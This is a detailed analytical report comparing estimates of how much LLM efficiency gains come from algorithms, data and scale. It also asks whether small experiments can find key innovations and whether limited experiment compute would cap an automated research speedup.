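The other estimate comes from a competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Since 2024, entrants have raced to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on eight Nvidia H100 chips, always using the same training text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), an essay by a member of Gundlach's group, estimates the total gain over GPT-2's methods at roughly 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year since 2019.

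| Breakdown | Period | Compute (FLOPs) | Measure | Baseline | Total gain | Architecture and training methods | Scale | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Wide range of published models | Loss on Wikipedia and news text | Earlier models | 22,000-fold, counted from 2014 | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 1.3×10²², extrapolated | Loss on web text | LSTM | 3,360-fold | 84% | 88% depends on scale | Not tested |
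| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁹ | Ten easy benchmarks | GPT-2 recipe and corpus | About 15-fold | 8–48% | Held fixed | 52–92% |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Up to about 4×10²⁷ | MMLU-Pro | Models from the first year | 7.5-fold | Not separated | 77–88% of the top models' performance | Not separated |
| *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* | 2019–2026 | Around 10¹⁸ | Loss on web text | Small GPT-2 | About 30-fold | All of it | Held fixed | Held fixed |

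The shares in the second row overlap because the Transformer is both a new architecture and a scale-dependent innovation.

### Different measures and starting points

Gundlach and colleagues trained and tested every model on the same collection of web pages, so better data could not contribute to their total. Better data probably contributed little to Ho and colleagues' total either, since they measured loss on standard texts. Benchmark scores reflect improvements in data much more directly.

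The baseline matters just as much, because a comparison that starts with GPT-2 leaves out the switch to the Transformer, which makes up 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total. On their fitted curves, that switch gives a 49- to 220-fold gain at the scale of Patel and Han's runs. If Patel and Han had started from an LSTM and all the gains multiplied, data's share would fall from about two-thirds to about 30%.

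"Scale" also has two meanings. Gundlach and colleagues use it for innovations that save more compute in larger runs. Mertens and colleagues use it for the direct effect of using more FLOPs, which the usual accounting keeps separate from algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model of their first year, Llama 2 70B, with the best of their last nine months, GPT-4.5. Compute contributed 2.9 to the rise in the left side of their equation, shared progress 0.7 and the developer effect 0.3, and the remainder subtracted 1.3. Compute's large contribution is compatible with fast algorithmic progress, since a 7.5-fold gain over about 20 months is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

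Their figure for GPT-4.5's compute is a third-party estimate, about eight times the largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls to 2.1 and the remainder shrinks to −0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that compute was the largest factor at the frontier.

The 7.5-fold figure is less certain. The published coefficients imply a gain of about 51-fold over the same period for the larger half of the models from major developers, but only 1.7-fold for the smaller half. In the full sample, the middle period has almost the same effect as the last one, which would mean that shared progress stopped in 2024.

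The studies disagree even about the gain from later refinements to the Transformer, which several of them cover. Gundlach and colleagues found a 1.33-fold gain from these refinements, while Patel and Han found a 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues' experiments predict 2.85-fold. Some of the disagreement is due to method, since the 1.33-fold figure comes from comparing fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7-fold. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* suggests that some speedrun tricks work only in small models or only for that contest, but also that the earlier study probably missed some innovations. If the refinements gave a 3.7-fold gain, the scale-invariant share of Gundlach and colleagues' total would rise from 12% to about 22%.

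### Selection bias

The total these studies try to explain may be wrong. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If laboratories with better methods also use more compute, a statistical fit attributes some of the effect of those methods to compute.

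Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a test score. In 2023, laboratory A uses ten times as much compute as laboratory B, and its methods are twice as efficient. Its effective compute is 20 times B's, so it scores 13 points higher. An analyst who assumes that the two laboratories' methods are equally efficient concludes that ten times the compute adds 13 points. By 2024, both laboratories use five times as much compute as in 2023, and their methods are three times as efficient. Their effective compute has grown 15-fold, and their scores have risen by 11.8 points. The analyst credits 9.1 of those points to compute and the other 2.7 to algorithms. At 13 points per tenfold increase, 2.7 points implies that efficiency rose only 1.6-fold, when it actually rose threefold. If A's methods had been half as efficient as B's in 2023, the same calculation would have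 overestimated the threefold gain as 9.6-fold.

Whitfill thinks the bias could be upward or downward. A company with strong data engineering may have both the largest datasets and the best algorithms, but a company with better algorithms may need less training data to stay ahead. He simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. With a correlation of 0.5 between dataset size and the quality of methods, the estimated rate was 16.5%, and with a correlation of −0.5 it was 93%. He cautions that these figures depend on his assumption about how much laboratories differ.

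He also offers a rough correction to the estimated rate of progress, which is calculated by dividing by the scaling exponent for data. Controlled experiments put this exponent at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04, so the experimental value would make the rate about nine times lower. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls this potentially quite a devastating rebuttal of his own paper.

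The ninefold correction is probably too large. It would turn a 22,000-fold gain into a threefold one, less than the roughly eightfold advantage over LSTMs that Gundlach and colleagues measured directly in tiny Transformers. It also conflicts with Whitfill's own formula for the bias. With r as the true annual rate of progress, g as the growth rate of datasets and k as the estimated exponent divided by the true one, that formula can be written as

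estimated rate = (r + g)/k − g

Here k is about 0.11 and the estimated rate is about 0.9. If datasets grew by more than about 11% a year, r would have to be negative, meaning methods got worse. Whitfill's simulation results imply that the datasets in the collection grew much faster than that. Selection therefore cannot explain the whole gap between the exponents. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill accepts that it could have many other causes.

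In Mertens and colleagues' estimates of developer effects, Microsoft uses compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers do, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Microsoft's Phi models are known for carefully made training data, so part of its advantage may be data. Including developer effects reduces selection bias only if each developer's advantage stays constant. Efficiency also varies among models from the same company, by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Developers of larger models tended to be less efficient, which would make progress look too fast, but this trend was not statistically significant.

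### Byrnes's five categories

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that people use "algorithmic progress" for five different things, one of which is improvement to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, he allows about a threefold gain from mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold from the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues reviewed, and twofold from changes they left out. Multiplying these gives roughly his limit of tenfold since 2018.

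Another category is methods for handling long passages. A Transformer keeps a record of every earlier token. In the original design, this record took up so much memory for long passages that the chips would have sat almost idle. A 2019 change made the record much smaller but lowered performance, and later versions recovered most of the loss. Byrnes considers these methods very important but has no figure for their effect.

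He treats engineering for particular hardware separately, because it saves time and money without reducing the number of FLOPs. He thinks it could speed up a hasty first implementation 20-fold, and a well-developed one perhaps threefold, before reaching a ceiling. The speedrun is consistent with a ceiling, because its starting code was already well optimised and *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that savings other than FLOP reductions contributed only 1.1-fold after that.

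The remaining categories are better data and changes that Byrnes does not regard as efficiency gains. These changes include training on human preferences, reasoning before answering, handling images and using tools.

One commenter objected that many of these changes can be measured as efficiency gains, because a small model trained with reinforcement learning can match a larger one trained without it. This is true on benchmarks. Byrnes replied that Ho and colleagues measured loss and that Amodei's wording did not seem to cover reinforcement learning, so he thought neither claim depended on such gains. The commenter agreed about Amodei, who discusses reinforcement learning separately. The commenter also argued that data and algorithms cannot be fully separated, since practice tasks are useless without a method for learning from them. When two changes work only together, the share credited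 to each depends on an arbitrary choice of which to count first.

A more damaging objection is that Gundlach and colleagues' experiments were too small to show the full value of many innovations. Byrnes relies on that study, so his tenfold limit could easily be too low. He concedes that minor inaccuracies in its accounting are quite likely.

Another reader questioned whether larger runs inflated Ho and colleagues' estimate. After 2018 their dataset includes many models of different sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a good fit should show no progress. The inflation arises only if the fitted curve is too shallow for Transformers, for example because a single exponent also covers LSTMs. The reader added that time and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy.

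### The nanochat check

Byrnes tests his account on the falling cost of matching GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI trained that model on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each, or about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches it after three hours on eight H100 chips, for $73. Of the four factors into which Byrnes splits this 600-fold fall, only the one for hardware rests on a measured trend:

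| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's trend of 30% more FLOPs per dollar each year, over seven years |
| Learning algorithms | 5 | Guess |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5 | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | Guess |

His three guesses multiply to the 100 he needed, but many other combinations would too. He gives data a large factor because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat is trained on a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. The match shows that his account is possible, and he claims little more than that.

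*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* breaks down an earlier saving, from up to $50,000 for GPT-2 to $672 for Karpathy's 2024 replication. It attributes a factor of 10 to hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer FLOPs, which leaves slightly more than a factor of 2 for better use of the chips. The hardware figure is probably too high, because it assumes that an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second, which is Nvidia's rating for 8-bit or sparse arithmetic. The rating for ordinary 16-bit training is about half that. Using it would bring the hardware factor close to Byrnes's figure of 6 and double the factor left for better use of the chips.

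The essay also attributes less of the progress to data than Byrnes does. GPT-2 probably made about ten passes through a small dataset, for a total of 100 billion tokens, while the replication needed fewer than 30 billion. Some of this saving came from not repeating text and from a better choice of dataset size, so the essay estimates the gain from higher-quality text at only two- to fourfold. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes GPT-2 made, and according to the essay, its estimate could be off by a factor of three.

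The speedrun's 30-fold gain is also well above Byrnes's factor of 5 for learning algorithms. If the 30-fold gain applied to nanochat, data and engineering together would account for a factor of only about 3.3. It may well not apply, because speedrun entrants tune their methods for one small model and one target.

### What remains unexplained

The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' total. Adding their own estimates for better datasets and tokenizers would raise that total to about 17,000-fold and close most of the gap. But the dataset estimate comes from benchmarks and may not apply to loss. Byrnes thinks the tokenizer estimate comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which developers built a tokenizer from English text and used it for many languages. Nanochat's tokenizer compresses text at most 15% better than GPT-2's.

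He is also puzzled that the gap is so small. Gundlach and colleagues left out methods for handling long passages, which should explain part of the measured gain, yet their total nearly matches that gain. The true gap could be larger if the extrapolation is wrong.

Annual rates can also give a false impression of agreement. Gundlach and colleagues' total is equivalent to about 2.1-fold a year, and Patel and Han found 1.5-fold a year from data. Multiplying these gives about 3.2-fold, close to the roughly threefold rate that Ho and colleagues measured. However, the first figure is an extrapolated gain measured by loss, the second is a gain measured on benchmarks at small scale, and they cover different years. Better data should also contribute very little to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

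Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubts that either scale-dependent innovations or better data can account for the measured rate. The statistical fit in his 2024 paper attributed most progress to more efficient use of data, but small changes to the procedure sometimes reversed that result. He now estimates progress at about tenfold a year, including post-training, so even the generous product of 3.2 would leave another threefold a year unexplained. He calculates a slower rate, two- to fivefold a year, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Post-training might account for the difference, but developers publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to estimate a trend.

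## Whether landmark innovations could have been found with small experiments

Even if a few scale-dependent innovations account for most of the measured gains, researchers may not have needed much compute to find them. The Transformer already had about a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which one H100 chip at full 16-bit speed can perform in about a second. If most important innovations have a measurable advantage at such small scales, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding more of them. Otherwise, growing compute helped researchers discover the innovations as well as benefit from them.

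People who debate whether small experiments could have found landmark innovations often merge three questions: whether anyone could have had the idea without much compute, whether a small experiment could have shown that it works, and whether a small model gets the full benefit. A small team could conceive the Transformer and show that it worked, but only large training runs get its full benefit.

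### Eight landmarks

Conceiving an idea has rarely taken much compute. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that dates from the 1980s. Researchers described mixtures of experts in 1991, and rewarding a system for correct answers is the basic idea of reinforcement learning. The landmarks differ more on the other two questions. The FLOP counts in the table are estimates from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), and the judgements in the last two columns are rough.

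| Landmark | Original experiments | Could a small experiment show that it works? | Full benefit in small models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Two gaming graphics cards for five to six days | Only in part | No |
| Residual connections | Included tests on tiny images | Yes | Only if the network is deep |
| Adam | 1.8×10¹⁹ FLOPs for its variant AdamW | Yes | Roughly |
| Transformer | 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs | Yes | No |
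| Mixture-of-experts | 1.2×10²³ FLOPs for DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 version | Yes | No |
| Chinchilla rule | 1.05×10²³ FLOPs | Perhaps, with careful analysis | No |
| Learning from human feedback | Simulated robots and Atari games | Yes | Unclear |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | No estimate | Only with a capable starting model | Probably not |

Small convolutional networks had been recognising handwritten digits for two decades before AlexNet. Those results did not persuade most computer vision researchers that larger networks would beat other methods at recognising objects in photographs. It took AlexNet's larger training run, on a larger dataset, to persuade them. That run would count as small today, since one H100 could repeat it in well under a day.

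Residual connections are a better case for small experiments. The Microsoft researchers who invented them had noticed in 2015 that adding layers to an ordinary network eventually made it worse, even on its own training images. The problem appeared on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, and residual connections fixed it there. They did little for the accuracy of an 18-layer network but clearly helped one with 34 layers. The benefit depends mainly on depth, and a deep network can take little compute to train, so the researchers could test the effect of depth without training a large model.

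The Chinchilla rule is harder to classify, because small experiments had produced the mistaken rule that it replaced. The two rules almost coincide near 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so a developer comparing them at that scale would have seen hardly any difference. A researcher could still have measured how the best split of compute between model size and training data shifts across several smaller budgets. Since the error came partly from uncounted parameters, careful analysis could perhaps have caught it earlier. Proving the point to other developers took far more compute. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which required about 5.9×10²³ FLOPs. That is more than five times Barnett's estimate, so the estimate must exclude this model.

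In learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. Researchers tried this on simulated robots and Atari games in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The demonstration required a language model that could already write passable answers, though not a giant one.

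Reinforcement learning for reasoning depends even more on the starting model, and a researcher who tried it on a weak one could wrongly conclude that the method fails. The experiment may take little compute even when training the starting model took a lot.

### The compute behind published innovations

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed the published descriptions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they build on. He listed 36 changes to initial training that the developers used or cited as inspiration for what they used. For each, he added up the FLOPs of the experiments in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips, where the paper gave enough detail.

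Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOPs to develop. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same calculation, so engineers can check them with a few steps of training instead of a whole run. Some still need many chips to test. PTD-P, a method for dividing one training run among many processors, was developed on hardware with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under a legal cap on compute. Counting from his list gives these totals:

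| Cap on total FLOPs | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 of 36 |
| 10²¹ | 18 of 36 |
| 10²² | 24 of 36 |
| 10²³ | 29 of 36 |

He finds that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 and a limit of eight H100s would each have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations on the list. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the two kinds of cap exclude different innovations, so combining a cap of 10²¹ FLOPs with the eight-chip limit would have allowed at most 12 of the 36.

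The count also treats every innovation as equally valuable. In Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown, the Transformer provides 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and its experiments fit easily under the tightest cap in the table. The Chinchilla rule provides 16%, and its experiments exceed even the loosest cap. Small experiments therefore look more productive when innovations are weighted by gain. If a cap had also applied to final training runs, researchers could still have discovered the Transformer but would have lost most of its benefit.

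Barnett's compute totals leave out failed experiments, unpublished trial runs, later papers that confirmed an idea at larger scale, and the earlier work on which an innovation depends. Researchers therefore used at least as much compute as the totals show, but they may have needed less, because with fewer chips they would probably have run smaller tests and stopped unpromising ones sooner. His list also omits innovations that closed laboratories developed and used only in their own models. It includes nothing from post-training, so it has no bearing on the last two landmarks in the table above.

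Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOPs, the total used for a typical innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that rate and the fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute both held, the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank by about half each year relative to the largest training runs, though they grew in absolute terms. Researchers may have run larger experiments because they had more chips, so the growth need not mean that ideas became harder to test. Barnett finds that the FLOPs used rose with hardware speed.

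### Small tests of compute dependence

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) reach a less favourable conclusion about small experiments. The advances they call compute-independent correspond to scale-invariant innovations. Compute-dependent advances help little or even do harm at low compute, and become useful only with more compute.

They estimate from published results that the Transformer brought a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts models a 7- to 11-fold gain, and they class both as compute-dependent. They estimate gains of about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they class as compute-independent. The 50-fold figure probably overstates the gain from the Transformer's design, because it comes from a comparison with an ensemble, a group of models with combined outputs. Part of the gap comes from the extra compute needed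 to train several models instead of one.

The Transformer also fits their definition badly, because it had an early advantage over the LSTM. To support the classification, they cite a 2021 study of how acoustic models for speech scale, which found that LSTMs were more efficient at small scale. The Transformer's early advantage may therefore be specific to text.

The researchers tested several changes on two small versions of GPT-2. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the steps that the full-size version of their code needs to converge. The gain from a change is the number of steps the unmodified model took divided by the number the modified model needed to reach the same loss. Two of the changes alter how tokens draw on earlier text. Multi-query attention shrinks the record that a Transformer keeps of earlier tokens, and sparse attention compares each token with only some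 of them.

| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues take the first two rows as confirmation that compute-dependent advances improve with scale. But some of the figures for the larger model contradict each other. It reached a loss of 3.418 with sparse attention and 3.542 without it, so by the paper's method the gain must be at least 1. The loss with sparse attention is also lower than the 3.498 reached with layer normalisation, for which the paper reports a gain of 1.42. Either the reported losses are wrong, or sparse attention improved with size much more than the paper claims.

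The results for the supposedly compute-independent changes are also hard to interpret. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. At that rate, one more doubling would eliminate the gain, which is hard to reconcile with the wide use of these components in large models. The experiments covered only two model sizes and training was unfinished, so they can't establish a trend in either direction.

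### Large gains from small beginnings

Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the paper, drew a stronger conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter (Josephson, 2025). He writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, and he credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. The paper's own estimates put their share at 84% to 89% on the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and colleagues use. This is close to the 88% in that group's breakdown, though the lists of innovations differ.

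A commenter on Josephson's essay argued that Josephson had confused the scale at which an idea becomes useful with the scale at which researchers can find it. The final runs in the original papers on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention used around 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, and the commenter suspects that the first successful trials were 5 to 100 times smaller. Barnett's figure of 4×10¹⁹ FLOPs for all the Transformer experiments together is consistent with this. A single H100 at full speed could do that much computation in about 11 hours.

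The objection seems right about the Transformer, and almost as clearly right about multi-query attention, which is meant to make a trained model faster. In the original 2019 tests, it cut the time to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds and barely changed translation quality. Engineers can calculate how much memory it saves in a model of any size, so they don't need a large training run to predict that benefit. Sanderson and colleagues instead measured its training loss, which it was never meant to improve.

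The commenter concedes that these examples are not a fair sample. Very large gains are easier to notice than typical ones, so researchers are likely to find them earlier and at smaller scale. The unpublished methods that laboratories use today may well be harder to predict from small tests.

Josephson had anticipated part of the objection. Tom Davidson had argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier runs. Josephson answers that "small" now means something different at leading laboratories, where a modest experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of full speed perform about 2.4×10²² FLOPs, roughly 600 times the total compute for the Transformer paper. Experiments of that size may reveal a scale-dependent gain without a frontier run. This is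 a reasonable account of how laboratories work now, but in giving it Josephson retreats from the claim that the largest past advances needed large compute.

### Ideas that don't survive scaling

A small experiment can also make an innovation look more useful than it is at scale. Strict filtering of web text and some new optimisers looked better in small models than in larger ones, and laboratories spend heavily to catch such cases before a major run. OpenAI made "a number of very large de-risking runs" to prepare for GPT-4.5, one of its largest models, according to staff quoted in *GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a company podcast. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-written summary, reports that the team used scaling studies to check whether the benefit of each feature persisted. One of their more surprising findings was how differently the features scaled. Even after training GPT-4,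 OpenAI could not easily predict how new features would behave.

Google appears to test new ideas at progressively larger scales. In a 2025 interview quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and run larger experiments on those that still do well before adding them to the final recipe.

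In a hypothetical example, a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas with 10¹⁹ FLOPs each, then 50 of them with 10²¹ each and 5 with 10²³ each. The first stage uses 10²² FLOPs, the second 5×10²² and the last 5×10²³. The last stage takes 89% of the compute, although the laboratory first noticed all five ideas in the smallest experiments. Dean's process can therefore use a lot of compute even when small tests find every useful idea.

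Testing ideas in small models before larger ones filters out those that work only at small scale, but it also discards those that work only at large scale, because they fail the first test. Researchers can still keep such an idea if they have another reason to expect a benefit, as with the memory saved by multi-query attention, or if they measure how its gain changes across several small sizes. Otherwise they never learn that it would have worked, and they cannot estimate how often this happens from a record of published successes such as Barnett's.

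### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Small experiments can identify a promising idea even if it doesn't help at small scale, as long as its effect changes predictably with scale. For example, a method that needs 20% more compute than the baseline at 10¹⁸ FLOPs but only 5% more at 10¹⁹ is a promising candidate for a larger test. In the discussion of Josephson's essay, one reader pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousand times smaller.

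A more recent forecast is easier to check because the developers published it in advance and could not adjust the scaling law afterwards to fit the result. Marin, a project that trains models in the open, predicted a loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters and a budget of 10²³ FLOPs. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the finished model reached a lower loss than predicted.

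Predicting the loss of one recipe is easier than choosing between two. Take the invented scaling curve from the start of the report, with an irreducible loss of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.1. At a loss of 2.25, the reducible part is 0.55. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of G lowers the reducible loss by a factor of G^0.1, so the older method would have a reducible loss of

0.55 × G^0.1

The older method's loss is 0.01 higher for a 1.2-fold gain, 0.04 higher for a twofold gain and 0.38 higher for a 200-fold gain. A forecast with an error of 0.02 would easily identify an improvement as large as the Transformer but could not distinguish a 1.2-fold improvement from none. Such rough forecasts are good enough if progress consists mostly of rare, large improvements. If it consists mostly of small improvements, as Dario Amodei's account suggests, laboratories need either very precise small experiments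 or direct comparisons at large scale.

Loss is also the most predictable result of a training run. According to Deciphr AI, OpenAI's team said GPT-4.5 had subtle abilities that nobody had expected. A laboratory that wants a particular ability may have to train the large model to find out whether the ability appears.

### Why larger runs make some ideas easier to notice

Forethought argues that a scale-dependent innovation becomes easier to discover as experiments grow. A new method usually starts at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years tuning the old one and have barely begun tuning the new one. In small experiments, this disadvantage can hide the new method's benefit.

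Suppose poor settings make a new method waste two-thirds of its compute. If its true gain over the old method is 2 at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the measured gain is 0.67. The new method looks worse than the old one, and the researchers may well abandon it. If the true gain grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM does, it reaches 11.5 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. The measured gain is then 3.8, so the new method still looks better. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the Transformer. Someone there who built a bad one might find it 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times better, and would still notice the improvement.

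On this account, added compute partly replaces research taste, the judgement a good researcher uses to decide which unpromising results deserve another try. It also makes important ideas hard to miss for long. Forethought therefore doubts proposals such as *AI 2040*, which would slow the discovery of better methods while letting the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOPs by 2035. As the runs grew, undiscovered methods would keep getting easier to notice.

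The argument applies only to ideas whose gains grow with scale, and researchers still have to try them. In the example above, each test at 10²⁰ FLOPs uses as much compute as a hundred tests at 10¹⁸, so a laboratory with a fixed compute budget would see this idea's benefit more clearly but would have to leave 99 others untested. It is also unclear how many scale-dependent ideas remain. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances that Josephson's group found were the Transformer and designs derived from it.

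## Researchers and experiment compute as inputs to discovery

If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested. According to the compute-bottleneck argument, progress would then depend on how many experiments the chips could support, however many researchers there were. If good ideas also get harder to find, each advance takes more experiments than the last, so progress on fixed compute would eventually slow.

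How much limited experiment compute slows discovery depends on how well researchers' thinking can replace experiments. Researchers with more time could design better tests, choose more promising ideas or stop failing runs early, but perhaps only up to a point.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Here it combines experiment compute K and research labour L into research effort, the R of the idea-production equation:

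R = [s × K^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If K and L both equal 1 today, R also equals 1. The weight s, between 0 and 1, measures how much compute matters at today's levels. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If σ is above 1 (ρ is positive), compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of either makes up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1 (ρ is negative), they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^s × L^(1−s), and more labour always helps, but by less and less.

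If labour grows without limit while K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches s^(1/ρ). For s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so unlimited researchers of unlimited intelligence would raise the pace of software progress only about 30-fold. Tom Davidson uses this example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table shows how the pace rises with labour when s = 0.5.

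| Research labour, compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Davidson reports that estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate for US manufacturing of σ = 0.7, or ρ of about −0.4, to argue that a software explosion would soon end.

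Davidson keeps s at 0.5, but the ceiling is sensitive to this choice. For a company that minimises its costs, s equals compute's share of research spending. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate from OpenAI's 2024 budget that this share is about two-thirds. With ρ = −0.2, raising s from 0.5 to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

### Estimates from four laboratories

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research. If compute and labour are substitutes, automated research on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating when r exceeds 1. If they are complements, research effort hits a ceiling, and acceleration continues only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But if improvements did get easier to find, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly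 implausible.

They infer σ from what companies buy. When compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises costs buys more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift reveals the elasticity. With w as the wage and p as the price of a FLOP,

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

If the price of compute halves and a company responds by doubling its compute per researcher, σ is 1 and the split of its spending between researchers and compute stays the same. If it more than doubles its compute per researcher, the two inputs are substitutes.

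The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, with one observation per company per year. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. They used cloud rental rates as the price of compute. Their only source for experiment compute was a press report that OpenAI's research spending on compute was a third of its training spending in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year.

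Their first specification uses this equation as it stands. The second counts near-frontier experiments instead of FLOPs. If C is training compute, a laboratory can run

E = x × K/C

such experiments, where x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth the size of the frontier is informative enough, x is 1,000. The equation for estimating σ then gains a term for training compute:

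ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln C

The two specifications give opposite answers, and the contrast persists in most of the variations that Whitfill and Wu tried.

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
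| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for confounding | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, additional researchers achieve nothing without more experiments. The estimate of 0.89 is also below 1, which makes the two inputs complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as qualitatively similar. The bottleneck at 0.89 would be mild, however, with a ceiling of about 330 times today's pace if s = 0.5.

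### Why the size of an experiment decides the answer

Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth while frontier training runs grow a hundredfold. A frontier-size experiment then costs ten times as much. If a laboratory spends a growing share of its budget on compute, the first specification implies that it is shifting towards an input that has become cheaper, as buyers do when inputs are substitutes. The second implies that it keeps buying an input that has become more expensive because researchers cannot do without it.

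Whitfill and Wu's main argument for the second specification is that adding training compute to the first changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first were correct. In an earlier online version, they said they would choose the second if they had to, and concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck. They also conceded that the training compute term could worsen the bias if both specifications are wrong.

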